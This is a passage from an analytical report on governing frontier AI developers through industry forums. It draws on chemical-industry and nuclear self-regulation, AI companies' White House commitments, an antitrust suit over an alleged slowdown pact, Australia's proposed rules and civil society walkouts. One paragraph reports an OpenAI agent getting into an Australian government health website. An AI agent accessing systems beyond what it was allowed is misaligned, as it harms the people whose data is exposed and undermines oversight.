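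The officials' apparent broad agreement that current law is good enough mostly concerns the easier cases. None of them said that rival companies may agree to slow down, and Kanter believed that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. People who think competition itself is making AI development dangerous will find this unconvincing, and the kind of agreement they want is one that antitrust law exists to prevent.

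### The lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, triple damages and an order to stop the slowdown.

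Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

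These are allegations, and the companies can reply that several executives can say publicly that the industry should slow down without promising each other anything, just as several airlines can say that fares are too low. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors isn't enough by itself. Evidence that the companies had privately discussed training limits or release dates would help the plaintiffs.

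Even if the companies win, the case could make them more guarded with one another. If it reaches the stage where the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, the plaintiffs might ask for records of the companies' safety discussions, possibly including those at the Frontier Model Forum. Engineers who expect opposing lawyers to read their messages will be less willing to tell a competitor what went wrong.

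## Detecting and deterring members who do not contribute

When rivals have legal and commercial reasons to say little to each other, a forum can't easily tell which members are doing their share. An engineer may be quiet in meetings because her company's lawyers told her to be careful, or because the company has stopped doing the work and she has nothing to report. If the other members can't tell which, a company that has stopped can keep its membership and save most of the cost of the work.

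### Why weak performers want the label

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems for industries that try to regulate themselves: free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that the firms with the most to hide are the keenest to join. Moral hazard means that firms make less effort once they have joined, because outsiders can see that they are members but not what they do.

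Suppose a careful AI developer and a careless one sell similar models. A hospital choosing between them has to compare their safety policies and might notice that one is much thinner. If both developers join the same forum, the hospital may not make that comparison, so the careless developer gains a better reputation and the careful one loses an advantage. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this effect a smoke screen. After an accident, a company can also cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. Both benefits last only while outsiders can't measure what members do.

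### Responsible Care

American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, when their industry's reputation was declining sharply. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

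The Chemical Manufacturers Association made its Responsible Care program a condition of membership. The program's codes contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could revoke a company's membership, but it had never done so over Responsible Care when King and Lenox wrote.

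Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective-action problems in the program when it was only a few years old. The industry had invited the public to "track us", so the campaign group PIRG (1998) telephoned 187 plants owned by members and asked seven basic questions. At 72 of them, or 39 percent, callers couldn't reach anyone who would answer. PIRG was hostile to the industry, and its survey tested openness, so a plant that did badly may still have controlled its pollution well.

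King and Lenox measured pollution from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency. The program had only 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 substances by how dangerous they are, because a simple total in pounds would have been misleading. They based the weights on the amounts that companies must report when they spill each substance, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and line of business. A plant that emitted more than this had a poor score, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

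Companies were more likely to be members if they were larger, specialized in chemicals, or had names that business students recognized. Olson's theory would predict this, because these companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members were dirtier than non-members of the same size in the same line of business, which fits adverse selection. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

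King and Lenox's results are fairly good evidence that the program didn't make its members improve faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Members improved more slowly than non-members, allowing for differences such as size and starting level of pollution. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison could only use the few companies that joined or left during the period.

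The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The industry improved faster after 1990 than before, but members improved at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members that had already made the cheap reductions may also have had less room to improve.

The program may have done better on accidents. Data on 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 suggest that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. This estimate assumes that pressure from regulators over pollution affected accident rates only by making companies more likely to join, which is difficult to check.

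If both results are right, they may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while neighbors suffer most of the harm from routine emissions. A company therefore has its own reasons to use what it learns about preventing explosions. An AI forum without sanctions might similarly get members to act on warnings about model theft, but have much less effect on how they handle dangers that mostly affect other people.

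The association later made compliance and auditing compulsory, which the trade magazine Chemical Processing called remarkable for an industry in economic trouble. The emissions data end in 1996 and the accident data in 2001, before outside certification began, so neither can show whether certification made members cleaner. A good test would be whether the dirtiest members improved or resigned after auditing began.

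### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Like the chemical association, INPO is an industry body, and chief executives of member companies sit on its board. But it has far more information about its members than the association had about its own.

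The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked for lessons for oil companies after the 2010 spill, described how INPO inspected nuclear plants. About 20 people spent two weeks studying a plant's data, two weeks at the plant and up to two more weeks on the report. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest were engineers and managers borrowed for that inspection alone, and they could not come from the company being inspected. INPO inspected every site every two years.

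Each site received a grade from 1 (the best) to 5, based on the team's work. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that Michael Morris, who chaired a large electricity company, called chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success.

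Bad grades also cost money. According to an INPO account included in a report by the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, members have told INPO to send its evaluations to their collective insurance company, and the results affect their premiums. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also thinks the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on accident costs, pushed the companies to cooperate by making them in effect one another's insurers.

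If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive contacts the member's chief executive, and then its board of directors. If that fails, INPO can suspend its membership. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

The NRC backs up INPO's enforcement. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

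American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and the median plant is now available more than 93 percent of the time. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO in 1994, judged it highly successful, but INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine. Every American nuclear company belongs, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. Regulation also changed after the accident, and running time measures reliability more than safety. The evidence for INPO's success therefore rests on a weaker kind of comparison than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure.

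This oversight is also expensive. INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, or roughly $5 million for each of its 22 members, and most of it comes from dues. Members expected to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

### Hostages of each other

Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at the worst-run nuclear plant could close all the others. The oil spill commission reached the same conclusion about drilling, writing that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

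AI developers are hostages of each other in some ways but not in others:

| Condition | American nuclear companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 26 when the oil spill commission reported, 22 now | About as few, or fewer |
| Effect of one firm's accident | Threatens every plant | Can bring new rules for all, but may also send customers to rivals |
| Competition | Limited by regulation in INPO's early years | Intense |
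| Regulator | Licenses and inspects plants, and can close them | No routine inspector in the United States |
| Insurance | Collective insurer sees INPO's reports | No collective insurer tied to a forum |
| Measuring performance | Unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses, equipment failures | Few agreed measures of safety |

Competition is probably the biggest difference. A nuclear company in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Georgia, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. King and Lenox mention weak competition and the regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", as reasons why INPO may have worked where Responsible Care didn't. INPO has kept working even as competition between electricity companies has grown in some areas, so it can survive some competition, though perhaps not as much as there is in AI.

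An AI forum could copy the inspections and the private meetings more easily than the insurer or the regulator. The meetings might still have some effect, since few chief executives would want to explain a failing grade to the heads of rival companies. But Responsible Care also relied on peer pressure, which doesn't seem to have been enough, at least on emissions.

### Scoring companies on their White House commitments

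Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, assesses how far all 16 had kept their promises.

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they divided the commitment to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) into three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity for its weights, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it restricts access to the people who need it. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it did what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. They searched by hand and with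 an AI search tool for documents that companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent (four indicators). The average was 54 percent, slightly above the 52 percent that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must together have satisfied only about eight of a possible 15 indicators. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company had a perfect score.

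A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything. A company may have good reasons not to reveal how it catches spies among its staff, and some of the companies mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that the promises were public and that companies could reveal more without harming their security or profits. That is a convincing argument for more disclosure, but the scores still don't measure how safely the companies behave, because a company with poor security could score well by publishing well-written documents.

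The commitments were also vague. In July 2023, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could have argued that they never applied to it. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. To detect violations, a forum has to write commitments specific enough to make it clear when a member has broken them.

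The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, each with at least 60 percent. This seems encouraging compared with Responsible Care, whose members were the dirtier companies, but the Forum may not have caused the high scores. It admits only companies that have already published safety guidelines, and most of its members signed the commitments in the first round. Two of the 30 indicators also concern taking part in a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information, so membership alone could have raised a company's score by up to 7 percentage points.

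At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made further promises, which Wang and colleagues didn't score. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* describes the main one as creating policies that set out how a company will assess risks and at what thresholds it will act. According to Mengesha, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies that define triggers, name the people who decide, and commit the company to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards. Outsiders can easily check whether such a policy exists, but it is much harder to check whether a company would follow it if that meant losing a year's lead.

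The White House scores are also getting old, since they stop three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement to share information and nearly two years before the White House accord of 2026. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require each company to publish what it did about each promise, for instance after six months. This would also help show whether companies acted because of the promise or would have done so anyway.

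### From entry rules to expulsion

Entry criteria are the mildest way for a forum to deal with members that don't contribute, because they apply before anyone has done anything wrong. The Frontier Model Forum requires applicants to show that their safety reviews could delay a release, which keeps out companies that have no such reviews. Unless it checks again, the Forum can't tell from this requirement whether a member later stops taking its reviews seriously.

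Self-reports are inexpensive, and requiring a chief executive to sign one may prompt the executive to read it. But the people who write the report have a strong incentive to make it look good, and the experience of Responsible Care suggests that signed reports alone don't change much. Self-reports are more useful when a company has to make specific claims that outsiders could later disprove, such as how many tests it ran before a release.

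Outside audits make it harder for members to lie. INPO's inspectors talk to staff and watch them handle simulated emergencies, so a badly run plant can't pass with a good report alone. The equivalent for an AI developer might be to let auditors watch its staff respond to a simulated theft of model weights. INPO also borrows inspectors from other members, which gives it expertise that is hard to hire. Copying this in AI would mean letting a rival's engineers inspect a developer from the inside, so AI developers would probably prefer auditors who work for none of them, such as those the signatories of the White House accord promised to hire. King and Lenox likewise think penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have nothing to gain from hurting it.

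Suspension takes away a member's benefits but lets it regain them later. It suits a forum whose members need a steady flow of information, because a suspended company would immediately start missing warnings. But withholding safety information can endanger everybody, so a forum could keep sending suspended members urgent warnings and exclude them only from votes, research and use of the forum's name.

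Expulsion is a forum's most severe punishment, but it can also be the least useful. An expelled company no longer has to pay dues or admit auditors, so the forum loses whatever influence it had over the company. Competition law also discourages expulsion. It makes sense mainly when a bad member is ruining the forum's reputation, or when expulsion would lead a more powerful body, such as an insurer or a regulator, to step in.

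### When stricter rules drive members out

A voluntary forum can't impose a penalty larger than what a member would lose by leaving. In the earlier contribution game with no competitive gain, a firm is 6 better off in a round when it skips its contribution. If auditors catch half of the firms that skip, the penalty has to be more than 12 to deter them. But if membership is worth only 9 to a firm, it will resign rather than accept that penalty.

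The forum could try to catch more than two thirds of offenders, so that a penalty of 9 would be enough. It could also make membership more valuable. If members paid 5 less for insurance, membership would be worth 14, and a penalty of 13 would work. INPO's insurer helps it largely in this way. A bond that members pay in advance would also work, because a firm that resigns can't take the money with it. However, some firms might refuse to join if they had to pay one.

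Stricter rules can make the remaining members safer without making the industry as a whole safer. Suppose ten developers belong to a lenient forum, and each carries out 60 percent of the safety tests it has promised. The forum then introduces audits. Six members stay and increase their testing to 90 percent, while four leave and drop to 20 percent. The average rises only from 60 to 62 percent, and the four that left are now far more careless. If the main danger is an accident that any one developer could cause, the lenient forum may have been better.

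The calculation could easily give the opposite result, since companies that leave might keep most of their precautions for their own reasons. Lax rules could also drive out good members that don't want to share a label with bad ones. King and Lenox looked for this in the chemical industry and found no sign that cleaner companies were leaving between 1991 and 1996. They also didn't find dirtier companies rushing to join after the program started. Membership was stable, which suggests that companies valued the label enough to stay but gives little indication of how they would have reacted to tough audits.

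Mengesha expects companies to resist real constraints unless the rules seem fair, make technical sense and also apply to their competitors. A forum can try to meet the first two conditions, but it can't meet the third while some competitors haven't joined.

### Law as a threat

Governments can support a forum without passing a law if companies believe a law is likely. Chemical Processing acknowledges that the Responsible Care program may have begun because companies wanted to "head off an avalanche of regulation". Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes appeared only in industries that the public or government saw as dangerous, untrustworthy or out of control.

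But a threat to regulate a whole industry makes avoiding regulation another shared benefit on which companies can free ride. If good behavior by most chemical companies prevents a new law, the careless ones escape it too. The threat can therefore persuade companies to found a forum without making any of them work hard in it.

A threat against a single company doesn't have this problem. The NRC can close one badly run plant and leave the others open, so a plant manager who ignores INPO risks having their own plant closed. For AI forums, a regulator that could inspect the worst member would probably help more than legislators who threaten to regulate every member if things go badly.

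The oil spill commission describes two cases in which officials relied on companies to police themselves. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman ended the program four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed". The Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating coal ash while electricity companies followed their own voluntary plan. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The commission chose these examples to make a point, so they don't show how often self-policing fails. But its conclusion that industry bodies should supplement government oversight but can't replace it fits the difference between INPO and Responsible Care.

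### Australia's plan for mandatory rules

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security rules for every frontier AI company operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep their systems secure during development and use
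- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond when standards and rules change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The announcement included no draft law, starting date or definition of a frontier AI company. It didn't specify the size of the penalties or whether they would apply to directors personally.

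On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent that had got into a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate, and accepted all 18 recommendations. A parliamentary committee had already recommended similar duties in October, so the incident wasn't the only reason for the plan. Still, Anthropic and Google could now face Australian penalties partly because of what a competitor's agent did, which is the kind of shared fate Rees saw in nuclear power.

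The threat is still weaker than the one behind INPO. An American nuclear plant can't move abroad, but an AI developer might release its models late in Australia, or not at all, if the rules were expensive to follow. Delaying or withholding a release becomes less attractive as more countries adopt similar duties. Companies also can't plan for penalties until they know their size.

### Whether law would replace forums

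If Australia passes the law as announced, every frontier company would have to publish a safety framework, so publishing one would no longer set a forum's members apart there. A company that joined a forum mainly to look responsible might decide that a regulator's approval is more convincing than membership.

Companies would also have new reasons to work together, because they would all need to know what counts as a serious risk, which tests an independent evaluator should run, and when an odd event becomes a reportable incident. Developers that answer these questions together can share the cost and may end up with one test instead of five. They can also make a joint proposal while the government is still consulting. This work is partly safety and partly lobbying, and outsiders may struggle to distinguish the two.

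The US nuclear industry has had both a government regulator and an industry forum for over 45 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks whether plants comply with federal rules, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) judges them against higher standards that the industry helps to write. The NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects, so companies don't have to report everything twice. This suggests that law and forums can coexist for a long time, although INPO has advantages that no AI forum has.

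How Australia treats companies that admit to problems could strongly affect what they tell a forum. The parliamentary committee wanted to expand "limited use protections", which restrict how officials can use information a company has volunteered if they later take action against it. In its announcement, the government didn't mention these protections but accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar. Without them, developers would have more reason to hide near misses from a forum. INPO's members also risk exposure, since INPO has to make sure that the NRC hears about any breach of federal rules. But the NRC's own inspectors may find a breach anyway, so a nuclear company gains less by hiding it. An Australian regulator with few inspectors and large penalties could give companies more reason to keep quiet.

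The regulator might also give credit for work done in a forum. Suppose an evaluation costs a company $2 million and the regulator accepts a forum's audit in its place. Membership would then be worth $2 million more to that company, and the forum could be stricter before anybody left. If the regulator insisted on its own evaluation as well, a company with a small safety team might send its people to the regulator and none to the forum. The government hasn't said which approach it would prefer.

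## Keeping civil society groups and smaller firms in the forum

A company with a small safety team has to choose which meetings to attend, and most charities have even fewer people to send. Suppose a forum takes one person one day a week. That is 5 percent of the team's time at a charity with four policy staff, and 0.1 percent at a company with 200 people working on policy and safety. Even if both find the forum equally useful, the charity has much more reason to ask what else it could do with the day.

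### Why weaker members leave

In the contribution game, a rival firm leaves because it can save money or get ahead while others keep contributing. A charity has no models to speed up, but leaving gives it back staff time and control over its name. When a human rights group belongs to a forum that publishes guidelines, readers may assume the group approves of them. Even if the group argued against the guidelines and lost, its membership makes them look more respectable.

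The threat of exclusion also works less well on a charity. A developer that leaves may lose warnings it needs to protect its products, but a charity can still publish research, sue companies and talk to legislators.

*Understanding inclusion in collaborative governance* (Ansell, Doberstein and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on why weaker groups stay away. Some can't justify the time unless they see a realistic chance of benefiting. Others fear that stronger participants will use them to make a decision look legitimate.

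Civil society groups may also leave a forum because it doesn't cover the harms they work on. Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, summarize two discussions at a meeting in February 2026. Many participants, particularly those from poorer countries, saw safety as mostly about harms that are already happening, such as discriminatory systems and misinformation, and worried that too much attention to frontier risks would hide these harms. People who work with victims of online abuse said that AI safety forums often leave out those who see its consequences every day. Tewari and Hickok don't report how many people held each view. Treating these groups better wouldn't remove this reason for leaving, because a group that works on discrimination has little to do in a forum that deals only with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

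Small developers, like charities, have few people to spare, and larger members can outvote or out-argue them. But they sell models, so they may want the forum's warnings badly enough to accept rules they dislike.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, is a forum on free expression and privacy that brings companies together with human rights groups, investors and academics. In 2006, trust between internet companies and human rights groups was very low. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about the journalist Shi Tao that led to his conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. The companies that joined GNI agreed to let independent assessors examine how they handled government demands.

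The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, helped negotiate GNI's principles and was a member from the start. It resigned on 10 October 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked details of the National Security Agency's surveillance. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) explained that American companies couldn't talk about the secret orders they had received, so it no longer felt able to sign joint statements that relied on what companies said about their own security. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would find weaknesses that a government had secretly created.

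EFF didn't accuse the companies of bad faith, and acknowledged that many of them disliked the secrecy. It mentioned an older worry that such groups are slow to take a firm stand, but it mostly blamed the government, and GNI could not have solved that problem by changing its rules.

GNI replied that it appreciated EFF's contributions and would work with it as a non-member. It also said it had just admitted six new members and observers, including LinkedIn and the writers' group PEN America, according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*.

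The Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, last revised in April 2024, gives companies up to six board seats, non-governmental organizations (NGOs) three, academics two and investors one, and an independent chair also votes. If the board can't reach consensus, its most important decisions, such as changing the charter or judging whether a company complies with the principles, need the support of two thirds of the full board and at least half of each group. On a board of 13, two of the three NGO representatives or the only investor can therefore block these decisions. The budget and the admission of new members need only a simple majority, so the NGOs can be outvoted on them. GNI may have had different rules in 2013, but even with a blocking vote, EFF wouldn't have known what the companies were hiding.

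In November 2013, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) signed an open letter asking Congress to reform surveillance (GNI, *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform*, 2013). The letter was probably not a response to EFF, because GNI had already asked 21 governments in September to let companies disclose more. *GNI Presents 2013 Annual Report* (2014) reports that GNI published its assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in January 2014 and appointed a new board in March. EFF had said it could no longer vouch for assessments of this kind.

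Another member, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, left in 2016 over GNI's own decisions. *Why We’re Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) objected to the terms for admitting seven telecom companies and said that the board had retreated from checking whether companies met GNI's standards. GNI's annual budget was then well under $1 million, which the center thought far too small for a global watchdog.

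### The privacy groups and the face-recognition talks

In February 2014, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, began hosting talks on the commercial use of face recognition. According to the law firm Mintz (2015), the aim was a voluntary but enforceable code of conduct, which presumably meant that companies could choose whether to adopt the code but would have to obey it once they had. Civil society and industry groups both offered drafts. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* lists an ethical framework from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a set of principles from IAB, an advertising trade body, for the same meeting in May.

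Nine privacy and consumer groups, including EFF and the ACLU, walked out together in June 2015. Their joint statement (EFF, 2015) said that in 16 months industry participants could not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need a person's permission. The groups had asked for what they considered an obvious minimum, that people should be able to walk down a street without unknown companies identifying them by name.

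Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, blamed the companies' incentives, arguing that they had no reason to accept anything that might limit their business. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University said that most leading companies already waited for customers to turn face recognition on, but their trade associations argued for weaker protection than the companies gave (CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*). If he was right, the associations may have been speaking for their least careful members, and a forum could get further by inviting companies directly.

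The talks ran on consensus, but in practice this required agreement only among the participants who remained. The trade association NetChoice said it hoped the groups would return but that their absence "won't stop us" (news report reposted by Consumer Watchdog, 2015). Bedoya had argued that without those groups, nobody could call the talks a multi-stakeholder process. The remaining participants agreed on guidelines in June 2016 (National Law Review, 2016).

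The three-page document recommended, among other things, that companies disclose how they collect, store and use facial data. Industry groups praised it, according to Inside Privacy. Participants who had stayed said the 28 months of talks had left them better informed about consumers' expectations (Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*).

The groups that had left thought the result proved them right. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) complained that the guidelines merely "encouraged" companies to "consider" questions such as whether people had been enrolled voluntarily, and never told them to ask for consent. It said the guidelines' only benefit was that their weakness strengthened the case for a law.

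It is hard to know whether the walkout weakened the guidelines. The groups could no longer object to the wording, but they had won no concessions on consent while they were there. Leaving kept their names off the document. All nine groups left on the same day with one statement, which drew attention to the disagreement when nine separate resignations might not have.

### Access Now and Partnership on AI

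Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined Partnership on AI in 2019. It said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards. Because Partnership on AI had no power to bind its members, Access Now was always likely to be disappointed.

Access Now resigned about a year later. In its letter, it said that civil society's role was shrinking and that it hadn't seen Partnership on AI change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, and recognized that Partnership on AI's publications could never match that position. More governments were becoming open to such bans, so Access Now preferred to spend its time on the bans.

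More than half of the hundred or so organizations in Partnership on AI were non-profit, civic or human rights groups (VentureBeat, 2020), but this majority didn't give them control. The executive director, Terah Lyons, described a process of trying to reach consensus, and neither she nor Access Now mentioned a formal vote. Consensus favors members who are happy with things as they are. Amazon and Microsoft both sold face recognition, and as long as the members disagreed about banning it, Partnership on AI was likely to take no position, which suited the sellers better than the critics.

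Lyons replied that changing an industry takes time and that Partnership on AI had been running programs for only two years. As evidence, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the deepfake detection challenge, one of the two synthetic-media projects described earlier. She also said that the organization's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but she wouldn't name them, which makes her claim hard to check. On face recognition, she said that Partnership on AI decides case by case whether taking a position is the best use of its influence.

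A few weeks after Access Now left, Partnership on AI announced a database of AI incidents, which it had probably been preparing for some time. In 2023 it set up a policy committee that gave several civil society groups a formal advisory role, but nothing shows that Access Now's departure led to this.

The ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF had all led or supported bans on face recognition, and VentureBeat still counted them as members at the time. Opposing the companies on face recognition didn't force a group to leave, so these three may have expected less of the forum than Access Now did.

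### How well multi-stakeholder initiatives work

Resignation letters come from the most dissatisfied members, who also need to justify leaving. In 2020, the non-profit MSI Integrity took a wider view in *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a review of 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies in fields such as mining, farming, clothing and technology. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from human rights abuses or giving victims a remedy. It found that companies kept too much power in them, while the people whose rights were at stake seldom helped to govern them. It still thought the initiatives could be useful for learning, dialogue and building trust.

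Defenders of these initiatives can object that remedy is the wrong test. A voluntary body can't award damages like a court, and its failure to provide a remedy doesn't show that people would have been better off without the body. Even in its resignation letter, EFF gave GNI and similar efforts much of the credit for making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many companies now published transparency reports. Generalizing from the 40 bodies is also difficult because they differ so much in their members, rules and budgets.

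These points are good objections to the idea that multi-stakeholder initiatives are worthless, but a weaker defense of what some initiatives claim for themselves. If a forum tells the public that its members respect human rights, people can fairly ask how it would find out if one didn't, and what would happen to the victims. For a charity deciding whether to join an AI forum, the review suggests joining to learn and meet people, and looking elsewhere for enforcement.

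### Active management of inclusion

Much of the work of keeping a weak member in a forum happens between meetings. Ansell and colleagues call this work inclusion management. It consists mostly of building relationships by getting people to talk constructively, bringing their interests closer and helping them solve problems together. They expected incentives and mutual dependence to affect inclusion mainly through this work.

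The researchers examined 39 collaborations from an international database. These covered fields from health to drug trafficking and ranged from fewer than five participants to more than 20. The researchers combined close reading of the cases with qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that tend to occur with a given outcome. The results supported their model, and actively managing inclusion was especially important.

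Ansell and colleagues expect good managers to choose participants to suit the task rather than invite everybody to everything. Larger groups contain more people who can block an agreement, and may settle for one so weak that nobody objects. One simulation they cite suggests adding new members gradually, starting with those who depend on existing members.

A staff member at an AI forum might call a small charity before each meeting, explain the technical draft and ask which parts it couldn't accept. She could invite the charity to the group on reporting harms to users but not to the one on stolen model weights. This would save the charity's time and reduce the firms' worries about leaks.

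Ansell and colleagues call their sample exploratory, and the direction of causation is uncertain, since it is easier to build relationships with people who already want to stay. Good management might have helped with Access Now's complaint that companies didn't consult civil society systematically, because a director can organize consultations. It would have helped less with the privacy groups, who understood the industry's position on consent and rejected it.

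### Four devices

A forum can also write protections for weaker members into its rules. The table gives a rough judgment of four of them.

| Device | What it helps with | Cost in speed | Cost in firms' candor | Might it have prevented one of the exits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved board seats | Influence | Small | Moderate if the board sees sensitive information | Probably not by itself |
| Paid participation | Staff time | Very small | Very small | Probably not, as none of the leavers named money as the reason |
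| Published dissent | Unwanted endorsement | Small | Large if dissenters can describe private discussions | Perhaps Access Now's |
| Blocking votes | Influence and unwanted endorsement | Large | Moderate, as firms may settle matters beforehand | Perhaps the privacy groups', but there might have been no guidelines |

#### Reserved seats

*Filling the governance gap*, a comparison from January 2016, reports that most initiatives give each group of members an equal number of board seats, and names the Global Network Initiative (GNI) as an exception because it gave companies half. Under GNI's current charter, companies have six of the 13 votes. If a group can't fill one of its seats, its other representatives share the missing vote, so NGOs don't lose power when one of them is short of staff. Each group can also name alternates, which seems to be why GNI's *Board of Directors* page lists six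 NGO representatives instead of three.

However, a seat also takes time. GNI's board meets at least three times a year and expects its members to be active between meetings. A charity that accepts a seat without extra funding may have to take that time from the work that made it worth inviting.

Candor is a bigger problem for a forum like the Frontier Model Forum, whose members exchange details of unfixed weaknesses. Firms would probably share less if the board included an advocacy group that might later campaign against them or sue. The forum could give outsiders board seats but withhold those details, but those outsiders would then be vouching for something they weren't allowed to see, as EFF did. Civil society groups could instead choose a technical expert whom the firms also trust, who would see everything and report only whether the process works.

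#### Paid participation

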